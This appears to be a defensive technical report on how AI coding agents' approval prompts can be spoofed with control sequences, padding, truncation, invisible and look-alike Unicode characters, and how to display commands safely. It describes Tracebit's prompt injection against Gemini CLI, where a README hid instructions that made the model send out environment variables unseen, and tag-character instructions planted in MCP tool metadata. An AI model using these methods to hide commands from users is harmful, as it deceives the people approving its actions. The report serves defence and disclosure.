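In 2023 a researcher found that a script could rewrite the permission prompt of Deno, a JavaScript runtime. JuliaLang's *Interactive `run` permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI neutralization*, a copy of the advisory in the Julia programming language's security database, describes the attack. The heading of a Deno prompt names the program that the script wants to run, and the next line names the function that made the request. The script could supply the text for that second line, and Deno printed it unfiltered. In the demonstration, the script asked to run `cat` on a system file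 that lists user accounts. Its text for the second line moved the cursor up, erased the heading and wrote a new one naming `echo`, a command that only prints text. The rest of the prompt was genuine, including the question "Allow?" and the possible answers. When a user typed "y" to allow `echo`, Deno ran `cat`.

Deno always printed the same number of lines above the script's text, so the script only had to move the cursor up one line. The same trick worked on the prompt that Deno shows before a script stops another program. The demonstration worked on version 1.31.1 and, with changes, on older versions, though before 1.31.0 it worked only if the user had turned on Deno's unstable features. Deno fixed the flaw, CVE-2023-28446, in version 1.31.2.

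#### OpenClaw

Three years later, the same weakness appeared in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Tool titles could carry control sequences into its approval prompts and permission logs. The flaw, CVE-2026-35651, was in its handling of approvals over the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard for connecting agents to code editors and other front ends. OpenClaw printed the untrusted tool title inside a message that users had good reason to trust, as Deno had done with a function name.

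OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 as vulnerable. It includes no example of a forged prompt, so it is unclear how convincing one could have been. The Deno case suggests that an attacker who knew the layout could have made one very convincing.

The developers fixed the flaw with a single code change. OpenClaw now cleans each tool title at its source, before the title reaches the code that draws prompts or writes logs, so any screen added later will also show clean titles. The change also repaired OpenClaw's existing filter for control sequences, which had missed some CSI sequences and now removes them all.

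The database entry gives the first release with the fix as 2026.3.25 in its text but as 2026.3.28 in the data that automatic scanners read. It is safest to install 2026.3.28 or later.

#### Why the rating was only medium

OSV lists a score for the flaw of 4.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 5.3 under version 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-35651 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats the 5.3 from VulnCheck but adds no assessment of its own.

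The scores are low because the attack needs a user to take part and because the scorers counted only a minor loss of integrity, with no loss of confidentiality and no disruption of service. In both cases, they rated the attack as simple, possible over a network, and open to someone with no account on the user's system.

The score depends far more on the size of the damage than on whether the attack needs a user to take part. Under the version 3.1 formula, removing the need for a user would raise the score only from 4.3 to 5.3. Keeping that need but rating all three kinds of damage as high would raise it to 8.8, which counts as high severity.

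The scorers evidently counted the false text on the screen but not the action a user might approve because of it. There is a case for this, since a forged title does no harm unless the agent also requests something harmful and the user approves it. But an approval prompt exists to stop harmful requests, so a medium rating understates the risk on a machine where the prompt is the main barrier. The rating seems about right where a sandbox would contain the approved command.

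VulnCheck scored the Claude HUD flaw under version 4.0 as well, and on rather different assumptions:

| Factor | OpenClaw | Claude HUD |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack comes from | The network | The user's own machine |
| Access the attacker needs first | None | A basic account |
| What the user has to do | Use the tool normally | Take some specific action |
| Damage to the tool itself | Minor loss of integrity | None |
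| Damage to other systems | None | Minor loss of confidentiality and integrity |
| Score | 5.3 (medium) | 2.4 (low) |

Both flaws could show the user a fake prompt, yet one score is more than twice the other. Some of the gap is reasonable, because OpenClaw's flaw was in the prompt itself and Claude HUD's was in a status display. The assumption that an attacker needs an account is harder to justify, since the author of a downloaded archive doesn't need one. Anyone who uses these scores to decide what to fix first should also read the assumptions behind them.

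#### Evidence of use

No public evidence shows that anyone used the OpenClaw flaw against a real user. Wiz's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), a page in the security company's vulnerability database, records that the flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged prompt disappears from the screen once the user answers it, and the permission log, where an investigator would look next, had the same flaw.

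#### Commands inside skills

The command text itself can also come from outside. A Claude Code skill, for example, can contain shell commands written by the skill's author. Since 5 October 2026, Claude Code has refused to run any of these commands that contain raw control characters other than tabs and line breaks, including ESC, carriage returns and backspaces, and it shows the user where the characters are. Because it rejects the command instead of cleaning it, the user never sees a cleaned version that differs from the one that runs.

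Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) reports that two months earlier Anthropic had fixed a flaw in which tabs or invisible characters hid part of a command from the approval dialog.

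## How can padding, truncation and invisible characters hide part of a command?

A tool can remove every control character from a command and still mislead the user about it. The shell receives all of the remaining text, but that text may be too long to fit in the prompt, or it may contain characters that are invisible or look like other characters.

### The first 240 characters

Many interfaces shorten long text by displaying only the beginning. If a prompt shows only the first *n* characters of a command, all commands with the same first *n* characters look alike. Careful reading doesn't help, because the characters that differ aren't on the screen.

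Suppose *n* is 240 and the command is `ls notes`, which has eight characters. Adding 232 spaces brings it to 240. In the table, `&&` makes the shell run another command if the first one succeeds.

| Executed command | Length | What the user can read |
|---|---|---|
| `ls notes` | 8 | `ls notes` |
| `ls notes`, 232 spaces, `&& pwd` | 246 | `ls notes` |
| `ls notes`, 232 spaces, `&& ls music` | 251 | `ls notes` |

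None of these commands contains a control character, so a filter for control characters would pass all three unchanged. Ten hidden characters allow about 60 quintillion possible endings, even if the attacker uses only the 95 printable ASCII characters.

Padding with spaces makes the visible part of the command look complete. If an attacker filled the 240 characters with folder names instead, the text would probably break off in the middle of a name, and the user would know that there was more. The shell also ignores extra spaces between words, so they don't change what the command does.

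Cutting the text at a different point still hides part of it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has shortened long file paths in the middle since August 2026 to keep them on one line. Two paths with the same beginning and end can therefore look identical. An ellipsis shows that something is missing, but only if the user notices it. In a window 80 columns wide, an ellipsis printed straight after the 240th character would appear on the fourth row, below two blank rows.

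### Spaces in Gemini CLI

In June 2025 the security company Tracebit found that it could make Gemini CLI run a command the user had neither approved nor seen. The attack relied on two separate flaws, only one of which involved the display.

Tracebit built a small project with two files, a harmless Python script and a README. The README contained the full text of the GNU General Public License, a very common software licence, with instructions for the model hidden inside it. A developer would recognise the licence within a few words and stop reading, but the model would read to the end.

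When the user asked about the project, the model first proposed a harmless `grep` command to search the README for setup instructions. Gemini CLI asked for approval and offered to allow `grep` for the rest of the session. Many users would accept the offer, since a first search often fails to find the right text. The model next proposed a longer command that began with another `grep` search and then sent the user's environment variables to an outside server.

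A flaw in Gemini CLI's allowlist check let this command run without an approval prompt. The check identified the whole string by the program named at the start, so it treated everything as `grep`. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* explains that an attacker could add a different command after an operator such as a semicolon, which separates two commands.

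Gemini CLI normally printed every command it ran, including those on the allowlist. But if a command contained a long run of spaces and produced some output, the display flaw hid whatever followed the spaces. The user therefore saw only an ordinary search and its result.

This means that the padding hid the record of a command that had already run. It did not trick the user into approving that command, because no prompt for it ever appeared. An accurate record could at least have prompted the user to replace the stolen passwords and access keys. There was little else to check, since Gemini CLI's own log files seemed to contain the user's requests but not the commands the model had run. (SC Media describes the display flaw as hiding a command's results, but in Tracebit's account the missing text was part of the command itself.)

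Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, and Tracebit reported the problem two days later. Google initially rated it P2 for priority and S4 for severity, where lower numbers are more serious. On 23 July it raised the ratings to P1 and S1, close to the top of both scales, and on 25 July it released a fix in version 0.1.14. Tracebit published its findings on 28 July. By then, several other people had independently found at least the matching flaw.

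When Tracebit tried the same attack on version 0.1.14, the malicious command was clearly visible and the tool asked the user to approve the additional programs in the command. Google had to fix both the display and the matching. With only the display fixed, the command would still have run before the user could read it. Padding might have hidden the dangerous part in the approval prompt if Google had fixed only the matching. Google's comment on the findings focused on sandboxing, which was off by default.

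Tracebit also examined Codex and Claude Code and found no sign that the attack worked on them. It credited their more careful parsing of commands and models that seemed more resistant to prompt injection. But a year later, Anthropic fixed a similar pair of flaws in Claude Code. According to Classmethod, the update of 6 August 2026 stopped tabs and invisible characters from hiding part of a command in the approval dialog. It also stopped specially written commands from hiding some of their contents from the permission checks. Claude Code's display flaw was arguably worse than Gemini CLI's, because it affected the dialog where the user decides whether to approve a command.

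Later that month, Anthropic stopped offering "don't ask again" when a permission dialog can't display its full contents. That would have kept users from giving standing approval to a padded command, but it wouldn't have stopped Tracebit's attack, which got that approval with a short, fully visible `grep`.

### Shortened commands in OpenClaw

The OpenClaw agent, whose tool titles could carry control sequences into its approval prompts, also had a flaw much like the 240-character example. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), the prompt could show a shortened version of a very long command, while OpenClaw kept the original and ran it after approval. The user could therefore approve a command after seeing only its harmless beginning.

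This flaw, CVE-2026-53829, defeated the purpose of the approval prompt because it misled users before they decided whether to approve a command. According to Miggo's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9*, only authenticated callers who could already submit commands for approval could exploit it. OpenClaw version 2026.5.18 fixed the flaw by refusing oversized requests.

GitLab lists a severity score of 8.0 out of 10 under CVSS version 3.1, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) lists 8.5 under version 4.0. Both scores count as high and are well above those for the flaw in OpenClaw's tool titles. This time the scorers counted the damage the approved command could do, and rated it high for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

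Three months earlier, OpenClaw's developers had fixed the same mistake elsewhere in the product. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26320* (2026) describes a confirmation dialog in the macOS desktop app, which was still in beta. A link that began with `openclaw://` could open the app and pass a message to the agent. The app asked the user to confirm unless the link included a key for unattended use. The dialog displayed only the first 240 characters of the message, but clicking "Run" sent the agent all of it. An attacker could fill the preview with a harmless sentence and spaces, and put the real request after them.

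The dialog was an ordinary macOS window, not a terminal, and the hidden text was a message to the agent rather than a shell command. The same prefix argument still applies, because it holds for any preview, whatever program draws it. The flaw affected versions from 2026.2.6-0 until the fix in 2026.2.14, and GitLab rates its severity as medium, at 6.5.

According to GitLab, every version before 2026.5.18 had the shell-command flaw. So when the developers fixed the macOS dialog in February, OpenClaw's approvals for shell commands were still vulnerable to the same trick. Inconsistent classification in vulnerability databases makes this kind of repetition easier to miss. GitLab lists the macOS flaw under CWE-451, the category for misleading interfaces, but the shell-command flaw under two access-control categories. OSV lists the shell-command flaw under CWE-451.

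Even when a tool prints a command in full, long text can push part of it out of view. Anthropic has begun to account for this in Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions. Since 30 October 2026, users have not been able to approve an action from that list if the terminal is too short to show it.

### One line for a list of arguments

The display can also lose information even when the whole command is visible. A program can start another program without a shell by giving the system an argument list. The first item names the program, and each of the others is one argument. The system doesn't split items at spaces, so an item can contain spaces.

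To show this list on one line, a tool may join the items with spaces. The user then can't tell which spaces separate items and which are part of one:

| Argument list | Joined text | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` and `my notes` | `ls my notes` | The program lists one folder, called "my notes" |
| `ls`, `my` and `notes` | `ls my notes` | The program lists two folders, called "my" and "notes" |

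The difference is harmless with `ls`, but with a command that deletes folders, someone who approved deleting "my notes" could lose both "my" and "notes".

GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's `system.run` tool also trimmed spaces from the ends of each item in a command before displaying it, but ran the untrimmed version. If the first item was `ls` followed by a space, the user saw `ls`, while the system looked for a program whose name ended in a space. Linux and macOS allow such names and treat `ls` with and without the space as different programs.

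OpenClaw made this worse by using the displayed text to identify what the user had approved. The tool compared the text of the request with the approved text, found that they matched, and ran the other program. This kind of check can't detect anything that was removed from the displayed text.

Version 2026.2.25 fixed the flaw. A CVE Reports (2026) write-up of the advisory reproduces the new code, which checks that the two argument lists have the same number of items and then compares the items one by one. This distinguishes a program whose name ends in a space from the ordinary one. But if a prompt still trimmed the name on screen, a user could approve the wrong program from the start, and the exact comparison would succeed.

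An attacker would first have to put a program with the odd name in a folder where the system looks for programs, so CVE Reports recommends that users stop the agent from writing to those folders. OSV's entry for the same advisory (2026) rates the attack as complex and the flaw as medium, at 4.8 and 5.7 under the two versions of CVSS, while CVE Reports gives it 7.2. The lower scores seem fair where the agent can write only to a project folder, but the attacker has far less to do if the agent can already write to the program folders.

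OpenClaw's maintainers disclosed a related flaw on the same day. According to OSV's *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr* (2026), when OpenClaw ran a command through the Windows shell `cmd.exe`, extra arguments at the end could run even though the approval text showed only a harmless command. The audit record contained the same incomplete text, so checking it later would not have revealed the extra arguments either.

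### Deceptive Unicode

Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. It covers well over 100,000 characters, some of which can make two different strings look the same or make one string look like something else.

The best-known work on how this can deceive programmers is *Trojan Source*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, both then at the University of Cambridge. *Trojan Source* showed that source code could look harmless to a human reviewer while a compiler, the program that turns it into software, read something different. Most of the paper concerns characters that change the direction of text, but it also covers invisible characters and look-alike letters. The individual tricks were older. For example, attackers had already used direction changes to disguise programs as harmless files in emails.

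#### Direction-changing characters

English runs from left to right, while Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. When a line mixes them, software has to work out the display order, and Unicode provides invisible characters that override it. If one of these starts a right-to-left block before `abc` and another ends it afterwards, the screen shows `cba`, but the stored text is still in the order `abc`.

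Reversed words look odd, so an attacker needs to move whole pieces of text without reversing them. Boucher and Anderson did this by putting left-to-right blocks inside a right-to-left one. Text stored as `abc` then `def` can appear on screen as `def` then `abc`, with the letters in each piece still in order. With enough nested blocks, an attacker can put the pieces in almost any order. *Trojan Source*, the announcement on the Cambridge group's blog Light Blue Touchpaper, compares the result to an anagram.

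Most programming languages reject these characters in the code itself but accept them in comments and quoted text. Even there, the characters can reorder the display so that text moves across the visible boundary of a comment. In one example in the paper, a program appears to check whether the user is an administrator before it prints a message. The check is part of a comment, so the compiler ignores it and the program prints the message for everyone.

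The same could happen in a shell command. A command might appear to check whether a folder exists before acting on it, although the check is in a comment and never runs. Bash was one of the 12 languages Boucher and Anderson tested. They used zsh, a shell that can run much of the same code. Hiding a check in a comment worked there, and so did moving text into or out of a quoted string.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) extends the argument in *Trojan Source* to AI tools, which *Trojan Source* did not cover. The 2026 paper warns that someone who approves a command with administrator rights may approve a different command from the one displayed. The warning is reasonable, but it is based on what compilers accept, not on a test of approval prompts.

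Whether the trick works also depends on the terminal emulator. Some reorder right-to-left text, while others print the characters in stored order, which would expose the real sequence. Boucher and Anderson found similar differences among code editors in October 2021. Five of the nine editors they tested on macOS showed the false order, including Visual Studio Code and Apple's Xcode. Sublime Text ignored the direction changes, and IntelliJ, vim and emacs displayed symbols or codes in their place. Several makers changed their editors after Boucher and Anderson warned them.

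There is much less public evidence about approval prompts. Pasting a command into vim can reveal direction-changing characters, since they usually survive copying and vim shows them as numbers. But this only helps users who already have a reason to suspect the command.

#### Invisible characters

Other characters are invisible on the screen. One example is the zero-width space, which marks where a line may break. A filter for C0 and C1 control characters does not remove it, because Unicode puts it in a separate category called "Format".

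*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) gives an idea of how many characters such a filter would miss. Its researchers displayed all 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that had no visible effect. Only 65 of the 235 are control characters, so at least 65 of the invisible ones are format characters. The researchers caution that a character invisible in one program may appear as a symbol or gap in another.

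The shell treats an invisible character as part of whatever word it touches, so the character can't hide a second command the way padding can. If a zero-width space follows `ls notes`, for example, `ls` looks for a folder whose name ends in a zero-width space, and normally reports an error because there isn't one.

The danger arises when the attacker has created something with the matching name, as with the trailing space in OpenClaw. Boucher and Anderson tried this with function names that differed from existing ones only by an invisible character. Almost all the compilers they tested rejected such names, but zsh accepted them in shell scripts. A command can therefore appear to call a familiar function but call the attacker's instead.

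Invisible characters can also use up space in a preview. If a tool limits the preview to 240 characters rather than 240 columns, 232 invisible characters after `ls notes` can fill the rest of it without leaving a gap on the screen. The attacker would still have to put them where the shell tolerates them.

Finally, invisible characters can carry a message to the model. Unicode has a block of tag characters, originally meant for labelling the language of a text, that includes an invisible counterpart for each ordinary letter, digit and punctuation mark. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight ways for an MCP server to plant instructions in what it sends to a client. In all eight, the instructions reached the point where a client would pass them to the model, but only tag characters hid them from the view in which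 a user approves the server.

Rashidi's test covered tool descriptions, not shell commands, and a shell would not run a command spelled in tag characters. The test used a simulated approval view that stripped out invisible characters, so it did not measure what any particular product displays. Rashidi argues that the result applies widely because mainstream terminals, chat programs and code editors have no visible symbol for these characters. The 2025 test in a real terminal makes that plausible, but a tool can still print a visible code in place of each invisible character.

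Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reported in 2025 that instructions hidden in tag characters could make the AI code editor Windsurf use its tools, whereas other coding agents, including Amp and Amazon Q Developer, dealt with the characters before they could do harm. The post describes removing the characters as the most practical remedy but also suggests making them visible. For generated code, *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends that tools both show invisible characters as codes and ask for explicit confirmation.

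#### Look-alike letters

Some letters from different alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "х" and the Latin "x", look the same in most fonts. A command that contains the wrong one appears on the screen in full and in the right order, but the user misreads it.

Boucher and Anderson defined two functions that both appeared to be called `sayHello`, one with a Latin "H" and the other with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages, including Bash. Editors that had exposed the direction changes did not expose this substitution. On macOS, all nine editors, including vim, displayed the two names identically. A prompt that converts only invisible and direction-changing characters to codes would also fail to show the difference.

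In shell commands, a look-alike letter is most likely to appear in a web address. A download command may seem to point to a familiar site but connect to one the attacker has registered. The trick predates widespread use of Unicode. In July 2000, a fraudster registered paypaI.com, with a capital "I" in place of the final "l", to collect PayPal passwords.

In February 2026, the pull request *security* (ehedlund, 2026) proposed that Gemini CLI warn users about lookalike characters in web addresses. Its code searches each shell command awaiting confirmation for web addresses. If a site's name contains characters outside plain ASCII, the prompt shows both the original address and its Punycode form, the plain-ASCII spelling that computers use to look up such names. A Cyrillic letter can't pass for a Latin one in that form. The code also calculates how many rows the warning needs so that it isn't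 cut off in a small window.

The proposal recognised only addresses that begin with `http://` or `https://`, although the common download program `curl` also accepts addresses without these prefixes. It would have missed paypaI.com, because a capital "I" is plain ASCII, and it would have warned about honest sites with names in Russian or Japanese. It did not check program names or file names. An automated reviewer pointed out that file edits and questions to the user could also contain deceptive addresses. ehedlund closed the proposal the same day in favour of a new version that left out some unrelated changes.

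## How should a tool display a command before running it?

An approval prompt should show every character of the command without letting the terminal interpret any of them. The tool therefore has to replace each control character with printable text in a copy of the command and display that copy. Developers often call this showing the "raw" command, but the term is misleading, because the terminal emulator would obey any control characters in the raw text.

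A good test of a display method is whether two different commands can ever look the same. If they can, a user who carefully reads one may be approving the other. A preview of the first 240 characters fails this test, as do several filters that developers use against control characters.

### Replacing, deleting and marking

The table shows what different methods do to harmless commands. "Red" stands for an instruction to print the text that follows in red.

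| Command received | Printed as it is | Only ESC replaced | Controls deleted | Controls marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls notes`, return, `ls music` | `ls music` | `ls music` | `ls notesls music` | `ls notes^Mls music` |
| `ls notes`, five backspaces, `music` | `ls music` | `ls music` | `ls notesmusic` | `ls notes^H^H^H^H^Hmusic` |
| `ls`, space, red (ESC form), `notes` | `ls notes`, partly red | `ls ?[31mnotes` | `ls notes` | `ls ^[[31mnotes` |
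| `ls`, space, red (C1 form), `notes` | Partly red on some emulators | Partly red on some emulators | `ls notes` | `ls \u009b31mnotes` |

According to Trail of Bits, the simplest defence is to replace every ESC byte with a placeholder. This would have stopped all the attacks in that post, since each of them used ESC. But it lets carriage returns, backspaces and C1 controls through, so in the first two rows the user is no better off than with no filter. A developer who tested the filter only on ordinary colour codes would conclude that it worked. Filters that look for whole sequences can also have gaps. OpenClaw's developers had to widen theirs because it missed some CSI sequences, according to OSV.

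Deletion is riskier for commands than it looks. Once the ESC form of the red instruction is gone, the prompt shows `ls notes`, but the shell still receives a folder name that begins with ESC and four more characters. That folder probably doesn't exist, in which case the command fails. If an attacker has created it, the user has approved the wrong folder. Deletion also removes the best warning sign, because an honest command hardly ever contains a raw control character. (Someone who wants a command to print in red normally writes the colour code in printable characters, which the `printf` command converts.)

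The JavaScript library *strip-ansi* removes escape sequences from text, which can also remove information. In its usage example, a link to GitHub's website becomes the word "Click", without the address. That is fine for a library meant to produce plain text, but not for a prompt that asks the user to approve a command.

A tool could avoid the mismatch by running the same cleaned command it displays. The user would then see what runs, but it might be a command that nobody wrote, such as `ls notesls music`. A tool that has to change a command should show the new version and ask again. Anthropic added a step like this to Claude Code in August 2026 for when removing an unavailable paste changes a command's text.

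For commands, the safer choices are to show control characters as visible marks or to refuse any command that contains them. Refusal is simpler, and it causes little trouble when a model wrote the command, because the model can try again without the control characters. Claude Code already refuses skill commands that contain them. Visible marks are better when the user needs to see what someone tried to do.

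The best-known way to mark control characters is the caret notation of `cat -v`. Embrace The Red offers Python and Go functions that produce a form of it, and recommends that programs encode a model's output by default. Marking is more practical than deletion because the program can replace each character separately, without working out where a sequence ends. A Rust logging library in the code browser Searchfox handles C0 and C1 controls this way, so it also works on unfamiliar sequences.

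Caret notation can make different commands look the same. A carriage return appears as `^M`, but so does a typed caret followed by an M. A tool can avoid this by using backslash codes and doubling any real backslash, though this makes Windows paths harder to read. It can also draw its marks in a style that the command can't produce.

A tool can instead use a list of allowed characters, printing only those and marking or refusing all others, including ones its developers never thought of. This also catches zero-width spaces and tag characters. The list should leave out the carriage return and allow line feeds only if the tool shows where each new line begins.

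### When deletion is good enough

Deletion suits ordinary output, such as build logs and test results, because the tool doesn't execute the text. It can even reveal hidden text, such as the message that the jqwik library erased.

Since version 2.92.0 (May 2026), GitHub CLI, GitHub's official command-line program, has deleted control sequences from the automated build logs it displays. OSV's *CVE-2026-45803* (2026) describes how earlier versions passed these sequences to the terminal. Someone who could influence a log, for example through a proposed code change, could therefore alter a maintainer's screen. GCVE's *GHSA-crc3-h8v6-qh57* (2026) advises users of older versions to pipe the log through `cat -v`.

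That fix covered only the log commands. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026) reported the same flaw in commands that display pull requests, releases, gists (shared snippets of text), skills and the tasks of AI agents. Version 2.97.0 fixed those commands. The flaw reported in August was rated medium (5.3 out of 10) and the earlier one low (3.5), although the scores come from different versions of the CVSS severity scale. If every command had printed outside text through one shared function, GitHub could have fixed them all in May.

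### AtomCode's filter

AtomCode is an open-source coding agent for the terminal. The source code of *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*, the package that draws its interface, includes a filter called `scrub_controls`. It reads the text one character at a time and applies these rules:

| What the filter meets | What it does | What this would mean for a command |
|---|---|---|
| Tab, line feed or carriage return | Keeps it | A carriage return can still overwrite the line |
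| ESC and `[`, which begin a CSI sequence | Deletes everything up to the first character that can end the sequence | The instruction disappears without trace |
| ESC and `]`, which begin an OSC sequence | Deletes everything up to a bell character or another ESC | If neither follows, the rest of the command disappears |
| ESC and anything else | Deletes only the ESC | The next character remains as stray text |
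| Any other C0 control | Deletes it | Text that a backspace would have covered becomes visible |
| The C1 form of CSI | Deletes the whole sequence | The instruction disappears without trace |
| Any other C1 control | Deletes only that character | Any text that belonged to the instruction stays visible |
| Anything else | Keeps it | Zero-width and direction-changing characters get through |

This filter is more careful than one that replaces only ESC. It also handles C1 controls and backspaces, and its tests confirm that it preserves a Chinese greeting. But one of those tests also requires it to preserve the carriage return, so `ls notes` followed by a carriage return and `ls music` would pass through unchanged. Whether the carriage return then does any harm depends on how AtomCode draws the filtered text.

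The OSC rule is the most interesting because it can hide ordinary text. If a command contains the opening of an OSC sequence and nothing that ends it, the filter deletes everything from that point on, but the shell would still receive it. A terminal emulator would also have hidden that text, so the filter reproduces the false display it is meant to prevent. When the filter is applied to a model's prose, losing the end of a malformed answer is only a nuisance. The comments in the file describe the filter as protection for text streamed from a model and don't mention approval prompts.

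A second function in the file keeps colours and text styles. According to the comments, it is only for AtomCode's own text and should not be used on a model's output, because colour can hide words or imitate the interface, for example with a green tick beside a false statement.

### The order of operations

Even a good filter fails if the tool applies it at the wrong moment or to the wrong copy. A safe order is:

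1. Receive the model's request and decode it completely. A filter that runs before decoding would miss an ESC written as a JSON code.
2. Freeze the result. Keep the exact string or argument list where no later step can change it, and apply the allow and deny rules to it.
3. Make a copy and escape it for display. If the command is an argument list, show where each argument begins and ends.
4. Fit the escaped copy to the window, then add the tool's own colours, border and question.
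5. If the user agrees, run the frozen original.

A tool has to escape control characters before fitting the command to the display, because escaping makes the text longer. One ESC becomes two characters in caret notation and four in the form `\x1b`, so a tool that measures the command first may leave too little room and cut off the end. The tool also has to escape the command before colouring it, or escaping will remove the tool's own colours along with the attacker's.

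Crush, a terminal coding agent from Charmbracelet, went through several attempts at displaying commands safely. Ayman Bagabas wrote the first, *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool*, to display tool-call content without unintended formatting. The code splits the text into pieces, prints those that take up space on the screen, and shows the others as codes such as `\x1b` in faint type. This also catches a lone zero-width space, but an invisible character that Unicode attaches to the preceding letter would probably get through with that letter.

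Charmbracelet merged the fix with an extra step for Windows line endings, which include a carriage return and would otherwise have put a visible `\r` at the end of every line. The developers later withdrew the whole change in *Revert "fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool*, probably because, for program code, Crush added the faint type before running its syntax highlighter, so the highlighter received Crush's own escape sequences as if they were part of the file. Bagabas's version, *fix(tui): escape control characters in tool call content*, escapes plain output line by line and no longer passes the colour theme to the escaping function. These changes protect the conversation view but not the approval dialog.

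Codex CLI handled the third step sensibly from its first release. *format-command.ts* (2025) turned the argument list into one string for display and added quotation marks where needed, so the single argument `my notes` looked different from the two arguments `my` and `notes`. According to a comment in the file, the model often wraps its command in a call to `bash`. A tool should leave out such a wrapper to save space only when it exactly matches the expected one.

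Claude Code used to present `sed -i`, a command that edits a file in place, as a simulated file edit. Since 22 October 2026, according to Anthropic, it has shown the ordinary prompt for shell commands and run `sed -i` as written, so the command on the screen is the one that runs. But the user loses a preview of the result, which may be easier to judge than the command, and can no longer undo the edit with Claude Code's `/rewind` function.

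The fault can also be in the copy sent to the shell. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that on Windows, long commands could be cut short when they reached the shell. This can change what a command does. For example, a command to delete `notes/old` would delete everything in `notes` if it lost its last four characters. Since version 2.1.335, released around the start of December, Claude Code either delivers these commands whole or refuses them. The fix is for users on the Pro and Max plans.

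### Descriptions, titles, paths and buttons

The tool needs to treat the rest of the prompt as untrusted too, but not all of it in the same way. Descriptions and tool titles are never executed, so the tool can delete control characters from them without creating a mismatch with what runs. It should also keep each to one line, limit its length and state who wrote it. Anthropic partly adopted this approach in August 2026, when Claude Code began sanitising and labelling the descriptions of skills it copies from a user's account on the Claude website.

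A file path needs the same treatment as a command, because a cleaned path may name a different file.

What appears around the prompt also matters. Claude Code supports "mods", add-ons that can change how it looks and behaves. According to Releasebot, mods have been able to draw explanations above permission prompts since version 2.1.333. Claude can write its own mods, and since 9 November those have turned on without asking the user in auto mode and in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Auto mode can still show permission prompts, so unless Anthropic restricts which mods may draw above them, text from the model could appear there and look like part of the interface. A border that mods can't draw over and a label naming the mod would both help.

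The buttons and keys in a prompt also have to work as described. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates*, describes a flaw in which pressing Shift+Tab in a prompt's comment field approved the edit and gave Claude permission to edit files for the rest of the session, instead of closing the field. When Ishikawa tried the fixed version on a test file, Shift+Tab closed the field without approving anything. The same release fixed the dialog for deleting or replacing part of a notebook, a document that mixes code and text. When Claude Code couldn't read the existing content, the dialog used to leave it out without explanation. It now shows the reason.

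### Commands too long for the window

A prompt may escape every character correctly and still be too long to fit on the screen. Scrolling lets the user read the whole command. *Claude Code Changelog* records that in April 2026 Claude Code let users scroll by keyboard and mouse wheel through dialogs that overflow the window. But the user can still press "y" without scrolling, so a stricter tool would disable "Yes" until the last line had been on the screen.

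A warning is a weaker version of the same idea. Claude Code can open from a link with a request already typed in, and *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.85* describes a "scroll to review" warning for long requests. These requests can be up to 5,000 characters long, which would fill about 63 rows in a window 80 columns wide, more than most windows can show at once.

Other tools shorten the command and let the user open the full text. An automated test for the agent Hermes, *test cli approval ui*, gives it a command of 112 characters and checks that the prompt includes a "view" option. This option is enough only if the user has to open the full text before approving. The tool should also show a notice outside the command that text was cut, with the number of missing characters, because a command can contain its own ellipsis.

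Showing only the first line of a command is particularly unsafe, because a shell ignores a line that begins with `#`. An attacker can put a reassuring comment on that line and the real command on the next. Until April 2026, Claude Code's transcript didn't show the full command in such cases. Anthropic described the fix as "closing a UI-spoofing vector".

A tool should refuse very long commands, as OpenClaw now does. A model can usually split a long command into several short ones. The tool should measure length in screen rows after escaping, not in characters in the original, because 240 line feeds take up far more space than 240 letters.

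#### Codex CLI

Codex CLI tried a different layout in September 2025. Rose (2025), in *tui*, moved the command out of the approval dialog and into the conversation history above it, under the heading "Proposed Command". The dialog kept only the instructions and an optional reason for the request. This gave large commands more room, but someone who looks only at the dialog would not see the command.

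After the user decides whether to run a command, Codex adds a short record to the history. If the command has several lines, the record shows only the first line and an ellipsis. Codex also cuts very long commands to 80 graphemes (characters as a reader would count them). A comment on the first line could therefore make the record misleading, as it could in Claude Code's old transcript. This matters less in Codex because the full proposal appears earlier in the history, but anyone checking the session later should read the proposal instead of the record.

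A later change, *fix: truncate long approval prefixes when rendering*, deals with standing permissions, where Codex offers not to ask again about commands that begin with a certain prefix. One of its tests checks that the dialog doesn't offer "don't ask again" when the prefix spans several lines. Shortening the display of a long prefix is less dangerous than shortening a command, because every command that starts with the full prefix also starts with the visible part, so the user grants less than the screen suggests.

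Some evidence suggests that Codex approvals can still hide text. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes an approval that showed a command to activate a Python environment but not the harmless `echo` that followed `&&`. The expanded record also omitted the `echo`, although its output showed that it had run. OpenAI's support service called this a known limitation and advised users not to approve commands they couldn't see in full. This is weak evidence about Codex CLI because the reply came from an AI agent and the problem may affect a different version of Codex.

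For Gemini CLI the public evidence is older: Tracebit's retest in July 2025 covered padding with spaces, not control characters.

### What it costs

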